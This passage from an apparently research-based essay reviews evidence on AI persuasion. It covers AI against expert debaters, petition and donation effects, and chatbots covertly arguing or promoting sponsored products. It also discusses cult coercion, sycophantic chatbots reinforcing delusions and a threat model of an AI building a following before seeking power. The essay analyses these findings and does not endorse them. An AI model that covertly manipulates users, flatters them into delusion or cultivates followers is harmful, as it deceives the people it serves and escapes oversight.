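|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI | 13.9 pp |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. After they lost, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

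None of the 275 people in the debates and public groups had an estimated effect above AI's average. People within each group also differed little in persuasiveness, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. This is evidence against the premise that human persuaders differ widely in skill, at least in short text chats with strangers, where they can't rely on their reputation or choose a receptive audience.

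AI still failed to persuade many people. Among those who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

### The number of claims

AI only tied with the coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. Slowing it down reduced its effect by 4.2 points.

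The slower AI also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) predicted the average effect with an R² of 0.89. This figure describes group averages, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims predicts how much a particular person's views will change.

Accuracy mattered little to persuasion. The number of accurate claims (R² = 0.75) predicted the persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

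The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were therefore more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose them better or explained them more fully.

Earlier experiments had pointed to the same mechanism. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies based on storytelling or moral values did less well. Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power to train them added only about 1.6 points.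 Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried a simple form of the rehearsal described earlier. At each turn, a second model trained on past conversations selected, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for the most advanced ones. Personalisation added even less. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, instructions and training. The newer models in the contest with human experts reached about 14 without special training in persuasion. The two studies used different topics and control groups, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they give no sign of a rapid rise.

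Requiring an AI to be accurate limits its persuasiveness more when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had AI discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, depending on which side it argued. Telling it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. By contrast, when Hackenburg and his co-authors told a model to invent facts about ordinary political issues, it became no more persuasive. Most political positions have enough true evidence to fill a conversation, but false conspiracy theories don't.

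### How far more claims could go

The experiment with the slowed AI allows a rough estimate of what more claims could achieve. Going from 12 claims to 37 is log₂(37/12), or 1.62 doublings. It raised the effect by 4.2 points, which is about 2.6 points per doubling. If every further doubling added the same amount, the effect of n claims would be

effect = 13.9 + 2.6 × log₂(n/37)

An AI that made 74 claims would then move people by 16.5 points. To move them by 50 points, it would need another 33.5 points, which would take nearly 13 more doublings, or about 560,000 claims in total. At the length of the AI's actual messages, reading them all would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

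The 95% confidence interval for the 4.2 points runs from 2.8 to 5.5, so the required number of claims could be anywhere from about 60,000 to more than 70 million. The shape of the curve matters even more, because a straight line through the same two results would reach 50 points with about 250 claims. Diminishing returns seem more likely, though nobody has tested an AI that makes 200 claims. Each extra claim between 12 and 37 added about 0.17 points, compared with 0.30 in the 2025 experiments, where conversations usually contained fewer claims. People who already agree also have little room to move on a 100-point scale.

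Even if the curve is right, it limits only how far someone can persuade people by adding more claims of the same kind to a text conversation. A persuader might also win someone's trust over several months, offer them money, or find a much better argument.

The researchers could not tell why extra claims help. Each claim might persuade a little, or having many might make the case look strong. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. If this last explanation is right, an AI that could pick that argument in advance would need far fewer words. The small gains from personalisation suggest that current models can't do this well, or that people differ less in what persuades them than one might expect.

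### Getting people to act

AI can also persuade people to do things, at least when it costs them little. In another part of the contest with human experts, AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

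*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The best of eight strategies, which let the AI combine several techniques, increased it by 23.7 points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, at 16.2 points.

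They found no correlation between how well a method changed attitudes and how well it got people to sign. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight strategies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 15 cases the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and random error in the measured effects would hide part of any real relationship.

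But another of their results suggests that changing attitudes does differ from changing behaviour. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among people who did. Supporters may only need someone to ask them to act now. A campaign could therefore collect many more signatures while changing few minds, and a limit on how far AI can change attitudes would not limit its ability to mobilise supporters.

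AI can also influence what people buy, because people often have no strong preference between products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would produce a sponsored book 20% of the time. With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, the share rose to 61.2%, and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce it. With a chatbot instructed to hide its intentions, the share was still 40.7%.

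Most of these readers did not care much about the book they chose. When the researchers offered them $1 instead, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The chatbot strongly influenced which of many acceptable books people picked, but persuading them to buy something they didn't want would be a much harder test.

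### How long the effects last

Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were contacted again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the questions about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

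Opinions seem to move back quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If it had continued to shrink by about 60% a month, less than 1% would have remained after five months. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and topics, but it suggests that a small part of the change can last.

A persuader who can talk to someone repeatedly might build on the lasting part of the effect. If each conversation left 1.9 lasting points and these added up, ten conversations would leave 19 points. But if later conversations only reminded people of arguments they had already heard, the tenth might add almost nothing. Most experiments have included only one conversation, so they can't distinguish these cases. *Talk2AI* (2026) may help, with data from people who discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks.

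### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

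Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot often had no chance to persuade anyone. The researchers had chosen a subject related to jobs and money, and during the experiment they added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic.

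The tenfold difference is only partly due to some people never encountering a covert argument. Among people who encountered at least one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 SDs, twice the overall figure. The equivalent estimate was 0.14 SDs among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. Even compared with that estimate, the open conversation was about 2.6 times as effective. The tenfold difference is therefore roughly the product of a factor of 2 because the message never reached some people, 2 because effects faded, and 2.6 because the covert messages were weaker. The last two factors are uncertain because people who had a recent opening may differ from the rest.

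The covert messages were weaker partly because they were short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones. A company could make its chatbot argue at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the short messages made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they used it about as much as the control group did during the experiment.

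A determined company might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues found. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train it to be persuasive, or bias the sources it relies on. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The effect would probably have been even smaller if the issue had been more familiar and people had used the chatbot as they pleased.

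### From one conversation to a population

The table multiplies AI's initial effect of 12.9 points by exposure and retention, as in the earlier calculation for a chatbot campaign. The middle column assumes that 39% of the effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 experiments, and the last column uses the 1.9 points that remained in the later follow-up.

| Share of the population that has the conversation | Immediately | After one month | After five to ten months |
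|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 pp | 0.05 pp | 0.02 pp |
| 10% | 1.3 pp | 0.5 pp | 0.2 pp |
| 50% | 6.5 pp | 2.5 pp | 1.0 pp |

These are changes in average agreement with a policy, which can differ from changes in votes. They are also based on the assumptions that people who wouldn't volunteer for a study would respond like those who did, and that nobody argues for the other side.

Exposure to persuasive AI is probably low at present. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. The share of people who discussed the election at some point must be higher, since each person has many conversations, but few of the conversations about it would have involved a deliberate attempt to persuade.

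A covert campaign could reach more people with a much weaker message. If half of all voters used a chatbot with hidden instructions, and the estimated effect of 1 percentage point on a ballot question is correct, the result would change by 0.5 points. An open campaign with an effect of 21 points per conversation could achieve the same by getting 2.4% of voters into one conversation just before the vote, since 21 × 0.024 is about 0.5.

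The lack of visible effects from AI persuasion is good evidence that AI has not yet changed public opinion dramatically, but weak evidence about how persuasive it is once a conversation begins. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were superhumanly persuasive in practice, we should already see its effects, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. But a campaign that reached 1% of voters would change average opinion by only about a tenth of a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

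### What the experiments have not tested

The contest with human experts used only text, which suited AI. The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at about 150. In speech, humans could make their case much faster, and AI could not go much faster than they did without becoming hard to follow. Voice or video might also help either side build rapport, though recent studies of human persuasion have found only a small benefit from video over text. AI's lead over human experts might well be smaller in speech, even if it persuaded people just as much as it did in text.

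Long relationships could matter more. The persuaders and listeners in the contest were strangers, so the results don't show whether AI would beat a friend or a family doctor, or how persuasive it would become after a year as someone's companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with participants, but they studied the psychological effects of AI companionship, not persuasion. Four weeks is also short compared with the exchanges that have preceded some people's delusions about chatbots.

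The stakes were low in every experiment. People risked part of a £1 bonus, an email address or their choice of e-book. Ethical rules prevent researchers from having an AI try to talk people out of their savings, so the best evidence on larger sacrifices may have to come from fraud cases and other real events.

The participants also had little reason to resist. They had volunteered, and their pay didn't depend on whether they changed their minds. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who initially opposed a proposal than among those who supported it, so disagreement alone gave them little protection. But people can disagree with a proposal without being determined to resist persuasion. Researchers could test how well determined people resist by paying participants to keep their original opinions and by letting them stop reading, check the AI's claims or ask someone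 else for advice.

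## Whether cults and coercion can override a person's will

Researchers who study persuasion can't lock up their participants, keep them awake for days or cut them off from their families. Captors have done all of these things, and critics say that some religious movements get similar results without force. Prisons and cults are therefore good places to look for a method that can make people believe and do whatever someone else wants, if one exists.

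### American prisoners in Korea

In 1950 the journalist Edward Hunter introduced American readers to the word "brainwashing", a translation of a Chinese term. It became famous through the Korean War, in which Chinese captors made prisoners attend political classes, criticise themselves and inform on one another. PBS's *North Korea and the Korean War* (2004) mentions broadcasts throughout the war in which American prisoners called for an end to the fighting. About three dozen captured airmen also confessed to waging germ warfare, which most historians believe never happened. According to Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War*, when some Americans then refused to go home, a bewildered public used Hunter's word to explain why.

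Only 23 American prisoners initially refused to go home after the Korean War, and two of them changed their minds during the 90 days they had to reconsider, as *Former POWs go to school in Beijing* recounts. About 4,400 Americans returned, so fewer than one survivor in 200 stayed, and most of those who stayed left China later. Of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners held by the UN side, about 14,000 refused to return to communist China. Many had served in the rival Nationalist army before the war, and anti-communist prisoners beat and killed some who wanted to go home. Prior loyalties and fear can evidently affect how many prisoners refuse to return far more than political instruction does.

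The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning American prisoners for *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). He found that the Chinese had been much better at getting prisoners to collaborate than at changing their beliefs. They removed the prisoners' leaders, planted informers and withheld good news from home, so a prisoner with doubts had nobody he could safely discuss them with. They also started with trivial requests and gradually asked for more.

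The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied harsher treatment in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He interviewed 25 Westerners, most of whom had been in Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese who had gone through "thought reform", mostly in universities. Nearly all the Western prisoners had confessed to something, but very few still held communist beliefs years after their release. The Chinese interviewees had all left the country, so their accounts don't show how well the method worked on people who stayed.

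A prisoner who signs a confession so that he can sleep has complied, but his signature reveals little about what he believes. A later retraction does not settle what he believed either, because the airmen who retracted their confessions after returning home knew that their own government might prosecute them. A captor may need only compliance, but it usually lasts only as long as the pressure does.

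The CIA feared that communists had discovered a secret technique for controlling minds, and in 1953 it began a programme called MKUltra to find its own. It wanted drugs that would make people tell the truth, ways to erase memories, and a form of hypnosis that could make someone carry out an order against their will. Researchers gave LSD to people without telling them. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whom the CIA partly funded, subjected patients to weeks of drugged sleep, intense electric shocks and recordings played over and over. Some patients permanently lost years of memories, but Cameron could not implant new beliefs in them.

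Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKUltra, concluded that the program's methods affected people too unpredictably to be useful. The CIA's director ordered staff to destroy the files in 1973, so a success might have left no record, but the agency is unlikely to have abandoned a method that worked.

### The theory of coercive persuasion

In the 1970s, parents whose adult children had joined new religious movements began to describe them as brainwashed. Lifton's book gave this idea a more precise form. He had listed eight features of an environment that produces thought reform:

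1. The group controls what members hear and whom they talk to.
2. Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or divinely guided.
3. Members must strive for an impossible purity, so they always feel guilty.
4. They must confess their faults to the group.
5. Nobody may question the doctrine, which the group presents as sacred and scientific.
6. Slogans and jargon replace ordinary language.
7. When a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the doctrine wins.
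8. The group decides who deserves to exist, and outsiders do not.

The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer examined prisoners returning from Korea and later interviewed thousands of former cult members. She argued that a group could create these conditions without physically confining anyone. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), she describes recruiters who hide what the group is and what it will eventually demand. They fill the recruit's time, reward agreement with affection and meet doubt with disapproval. The recruit changes in small steps and never gets a chance to refuse the full commitment. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe thought that these methods could work better than Chinese interrogation, because they attacked people's sense of who they were as well as their political opinions.

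The American Psychological Association asked Singer to lead a task force on the subject. In 1987 one of its boards rejected the resulting report as lacking scientific rigour, though it said it didn't have enough information to take its own position.

American courts were mostly unreceptive too. Lifton testified for Patty Hearst, an heiress who had robbed a bank with the group that kidnapped her, but the jury convicted her in 1976. In 1988 California's supreme court did allow former members to sue the Unification Church for fraud, because its recruiters had concealed which organisation they belonged to. Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman*, a federal judge refused to hear testimony from Singer and Ofshe, on the grounds that scientists did not generally accept their theory of persuasion without physical force.

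### From a weekend workshop to two years later

If a group has a nearly irresistible technique, most people exposed to it should join, and most who join should stay. The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested this on the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls spending about two years negotiating access. She insisted on independent funding, and on a complete list of British members so that she could randomly choose whom to interview.

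Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join. Summaries of her results differ on whether 8% or 10% stayed longer than a week. The Spectator (1984) reported that 4% were full-time members two years later. Most of those who left did so voluntarily. When Barker said on the radio that the movement had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners insisted that there were many more. High turnover explains how hundreds could have joined while the total stayed small.

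An American study of 104 potential converts, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), had similar results. After a two-day workshop, 71% left, and only 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than people who dropped out late, but they did not believe the church's teachings more strongly or feel closer to the group.

Critics of Barker reply that 4% is a remarkable result for one workshop. At the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, only about 1% of the audience came forward, and they went back to their families and jobs afterward. This is a fair point, but the workshop guests had already agreed to spend days with the movement, so they were probably more receptive than a typical crowd. Barker also had no way to know how many would have joined without a workshop, so her figures give an upper limit on its lasting effect of about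 one guest in 25.

The limit may not apply to every group, or even to every branch of this church. Galanter reported that about half of the church's new American members in the early 1970s were recruited through deception. Some scholars think coercive persuasion better explains why people stay in cults than why they join. A member who has given up a job, savings and outside friends has a lot to lose by leaving.

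In 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, his settlement in the jungle of Guyana, most of them from poison. Some took it willingly, but others, including about 300 children, had little or no choice, and armed guards surrounded them. Jonestown shows that after years of isolation a leader can get some people to do almost anything, but its residents had already followed Jones to another continent.

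### How a weak method can look irresistible

Suppose a preacher converts one person in 100. After a million contacts he has 10,000 followers. A reporter who visits them will hear 10,000 stories, perhaps all sincere, of how nobody could resist him, but will meet none of the 990,000 people who walked away. To measure the preacher's power, the reporter would need a list of everyone he had approached. Barker's study was so valuable because it counted people who didn't join as well as those who did.

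Online fraud also relies on contacting many people to find the few who will comply. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to spend time on each person who replies. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that so many fraudsters tell an absurd and well-known story about a Nigerian fortune because it discourages people who would realise the truth before paying.

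Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, 100 of whom could eventually be talked into paying $2,000, and each reply costs $20 in labour to handle. A plausible email attracts 10,000 replies, including all 100 of those people. It brings in $200,000 and costs $200,000, so it makes no profit. An absurd email attracts only 500 replies, including 60 of the 100, but it brings in $120,000 and costs $10,000, for a profit of $110,000.

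AI could reverse this. If a chatbot handles each reply for 20 cents, the plausible email makes $198,000 and the absurd one about $120,000, so the fraudster switches to the plausible email. The number of victims rises from 60 to 100, even though the chatbot is no more persuasive than a human.

Some fraud victims also make large sacrifices, sometimes of their life savings, for a stranger they know only through messages. They usually think they are investing or helping someone who loves them. The fraudster deceives them about the facts, and they then act on their own wishes.

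### Whether an AI could build a super-cult

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that anyone could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. He can imagine an AI equalling L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not creating a "super-cult" that would attract people who are normally very disinclined to join one. Scott Alexander replied that we just stop using the word "cult" for leaders above Hubbard's level. He ranks Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany, above Hubbard. He ranks Mohammed, whom he calls a genius at creating movements rather than a manipulator, above Hitler. He worries about a level of ability above Mohammed's.

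Alexander is right that movements can grow far larger than Scientology, and that they attract many people who would never join a fringe group. But these examples don't show that one person's persuasive power was responsible. Hitler's party never got more than about 37% of the vote in a free election. Alexander cites estimates that 90% of Germans later approved of Hitler, but by then Hitler controlled the press and the police, and people had good reason to hide their opinions. Most people in the lands Mohammed's successors conquered converted gradually over the next two or three centuries, as Islam became the religion of their rulers and neighbours.

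As in Granovetter's crowds, someone who would ignore a lone preacher may join a movement once enough others have. An AI could try to start such a movement, but it would face the same uncertainty as anyone else about which ones spread.

It might instead offer each person a different cult. Like combining every human persuader's skills, this would achieve little if the same people are susceptible to every persuader, and there is some evidence that they are. John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed the Unification Church's first American converts for *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) and found that they were religious seekers before they joined, and many had tried other groups. A thousand new cults might therefore mainly compete for the same seekers.

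The evidence therefore favours nostalgebraist on whether persuasion alone can convert strongly disinclined people, and Alexander on how large a movement can become. Size may matter more, because an AI that won over one in 1,000 of a billion users would have a million followers, even with techniques no better than the Unification Church's. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* similarly argues that an AI could build a political following before seeking physical power, without needing mass superpersuasion.

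### Delusions after long conversations with chatbots

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who became delusional after long exchanges with chatbots. Many call this "AI psychosis" (psychosis is a loss of contact with reality). Researchers have used several methods to estimate how common it is. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched patients' records at a medical centre in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), and Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from users' messages. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Alexander asked 4,156 readers of his blog about cases among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends.

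| Source | Group | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 people in mental health care | 0.013% | Notes that describe chatbot use worsening psychosis |
| Aarhus University | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% | Notes that suggest any harm to mental health from chatbots |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.07% | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
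| *In Search Of AI Psychosis* | Readers' friends, families and co-workers | About 0.01% a year | Apparent cases that readers had noticed |

None of these figures measures how often chatbots cause psychosis. The hospital searches miss every patient whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots, and everyone who never saw a doctor. OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. Around 1% of adults have a psychotic or bipolar disorder, so signs in 0.07% of users each week would not be surprising even if chatbots were harmless.

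Most of the people affected were already vulnerable. Of the 28 patients Bergson and colleagues identified, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication, although 17 were having their first episode of psychosis. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Alexander had enough detail to classify 60 cases. In 19 the person had already been psychotic, in another 19 the person had major risk factors such as drug use, and in 16 the person had picked up strange ideas but was otherwise mostly normal. Only six people had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. He estimates the rate of such cases at about one in 100,000 people a year, compared with roughly 25 in 100,000 who develop a psychotic disorder each year from all causes.

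*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to a support group. Among people reporting their own experience, 55% mentioned an earlier mental illness. The figure for all reports was 32%, but this doesn't show that most of those harmed had been healthy, because the form for friends and relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses.

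Vulnerable people also use chatbots more. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey, found that people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI several times a day. If 5% of people are at risk, and 18% of them are heavy users compared with 10% of everyone else, then 8.7% of heavy users are at risk, compared with 4.6% of other users. Heavy users would then have nearly twice the rate of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

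Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. The harms in Morrin's reports began mostly between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. The timing fits a causal effect, but it also fits growing chatbot use and publicity. Individual cases show how a chatbot can make an illness worse. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, although they did not consider it the main cause of his illness. Alexander suggests that a small push could start a vicious circle in someone predisposed to mania, in which a grand idea makes the person too excited to sleep and lack of sleep makes the next idea wilder.

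The chatbots in these cases mostly seem to have encouraged ideas that users already had. In Morrin's sample, they had endorsed the person's beliefs in about half of the reports of delusions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with at least a moderate potential for such harm more often than of conversations in general. Encouraging someone's own fantasy is much easier than giving them a belief they don't want, so these cases are weak evidence that an AI could choose what a person believes, but stronger evidence that it could seriously harm a few people, whom it might learn to recognise.

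### Dependence on chatbots

It is also hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use makes people emotionally dependent or whether people who are struggling use chatbots more. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, and some may have chatted more because their month was going badly.

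The trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* avoids this problem because it randomly assigned people to friendlier or colder versions of an AI. On 100-point scales, versions that sought a relationship made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points more likely to feel understood. These versions had no detectable benefit for mental or social wellbeing after four weeks. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly AI and weaker with the friendliest, so a company could not keep increasing attachment just by making its AI warmer.

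## How people and populations resist persuasion and adapt to it

About nine in ten guests at the Unification Church's London workshops did not join, even after days of attention from people who wanted them to. Some cognitive scientists think this kind of resistance is normal. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people constantly judge whether a speaker and a message deserve belief, mostly without noticing. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch where everyone is going, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

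### Why communication needs wary listeners

Mercier, one of the co-authors, bases his case for vigilance on the evolutionary argument mentioned earlier, that listeners would have stopped listening if speakers had regularly harmed them. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he also applies it to other animals. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, and the dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness because a sick or old gazelle can't do it. Human speech takes almost no effort to fake, so something else must protect listeners, and Mercier thinks it is vigilance.

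Humans accept far more information from one another than other apes do, and he thinks this became possible because they got better at judging it. Chimpanzees, for example, generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. On his account, our ancestors did not start out gullible and slowly become more sceptical. If he is right, people who can no longer tell good information from bad should stop listening rather than believe everything.

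In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian replies that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. He points to research showing that people are very bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a well-known review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, found that people correctly separated lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Sperber and his co-authors answer that a speaker's manner is a poor clue, and that researchers should study how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. This is reasonable, since participants in lie-detection experiments usually know nothing about the speaker. But if Michaelian is even partly right, people's defences depend on most speakers being honest, and cheap AI persuasion could reduce the proportion who are.

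We can also infer little about any single deception from the evolutionary argument. If 95 of every 100 messages each bring 1 unit of benefit, and the other five are lies that each do 10 units of harm, a listener who believes everything still gains 45 units. Listening can therefore benefit even someone who regularly falls for lies.

### Repetition and unnoticed falsehoods

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people believe whatever they hear until they make an effort to reject it. Participants read invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When Gilbert's team distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and his co-authors object that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to care. A later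 experiment used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency for repeated statements to seem truer. Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977, after asking people to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) found the effect even for statements that contradicted what people knew. The effect is modest, however, and *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier and colleagues, 2020) found that people with the relevant knowledge could avoid it by judging each statement's truth when they first saw it.

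People talking with AI persuaders were trying to judge an argument, yet they barely noticed false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This is probably the strongest evidence against relying on vigilance alone. Most people can't check a statistic about housing policy in the middle of a chat, and these participants had little to lose by believing it.

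### The most a rational audience can be moved

Economists have worked out how far a persuader could move an audience with no such weaknesses. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider listeners who weigh every piece of evidence correctly, using Bayes' rule. Before the evidence arrives, such listeners must satisfy

sum of (chance of each result × belief after that result) = belief beforehand

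In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. She acquits everyone if she has no evidence, and convicts only the guilty 30% if an investigation always reveals the truth.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 60 and convicts them all. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, or 30%, as before.

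No investigation can get more than 60% of defendants convicted. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants, and believes each one she convicts is at least 50% likely to be guilty, her average belief across all defendants is at least 0.5c. That average must equal her starting belief of 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6. In general, the limit is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for action, so a judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third.

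A superintelligent prosecutor would face the same 60% limit, but the limit applies to the average over everything the investigation might find. If a particular defendant is guilty, a DNA test can rightly raise the judge's belief in his guilt from 30% to near certainty. Similarly, a persuader who is right can move a rational audience as far as the evidence justifies. The limit also assumes that the prosecutor must report the results honestly and can't bribe or threaten the judge.

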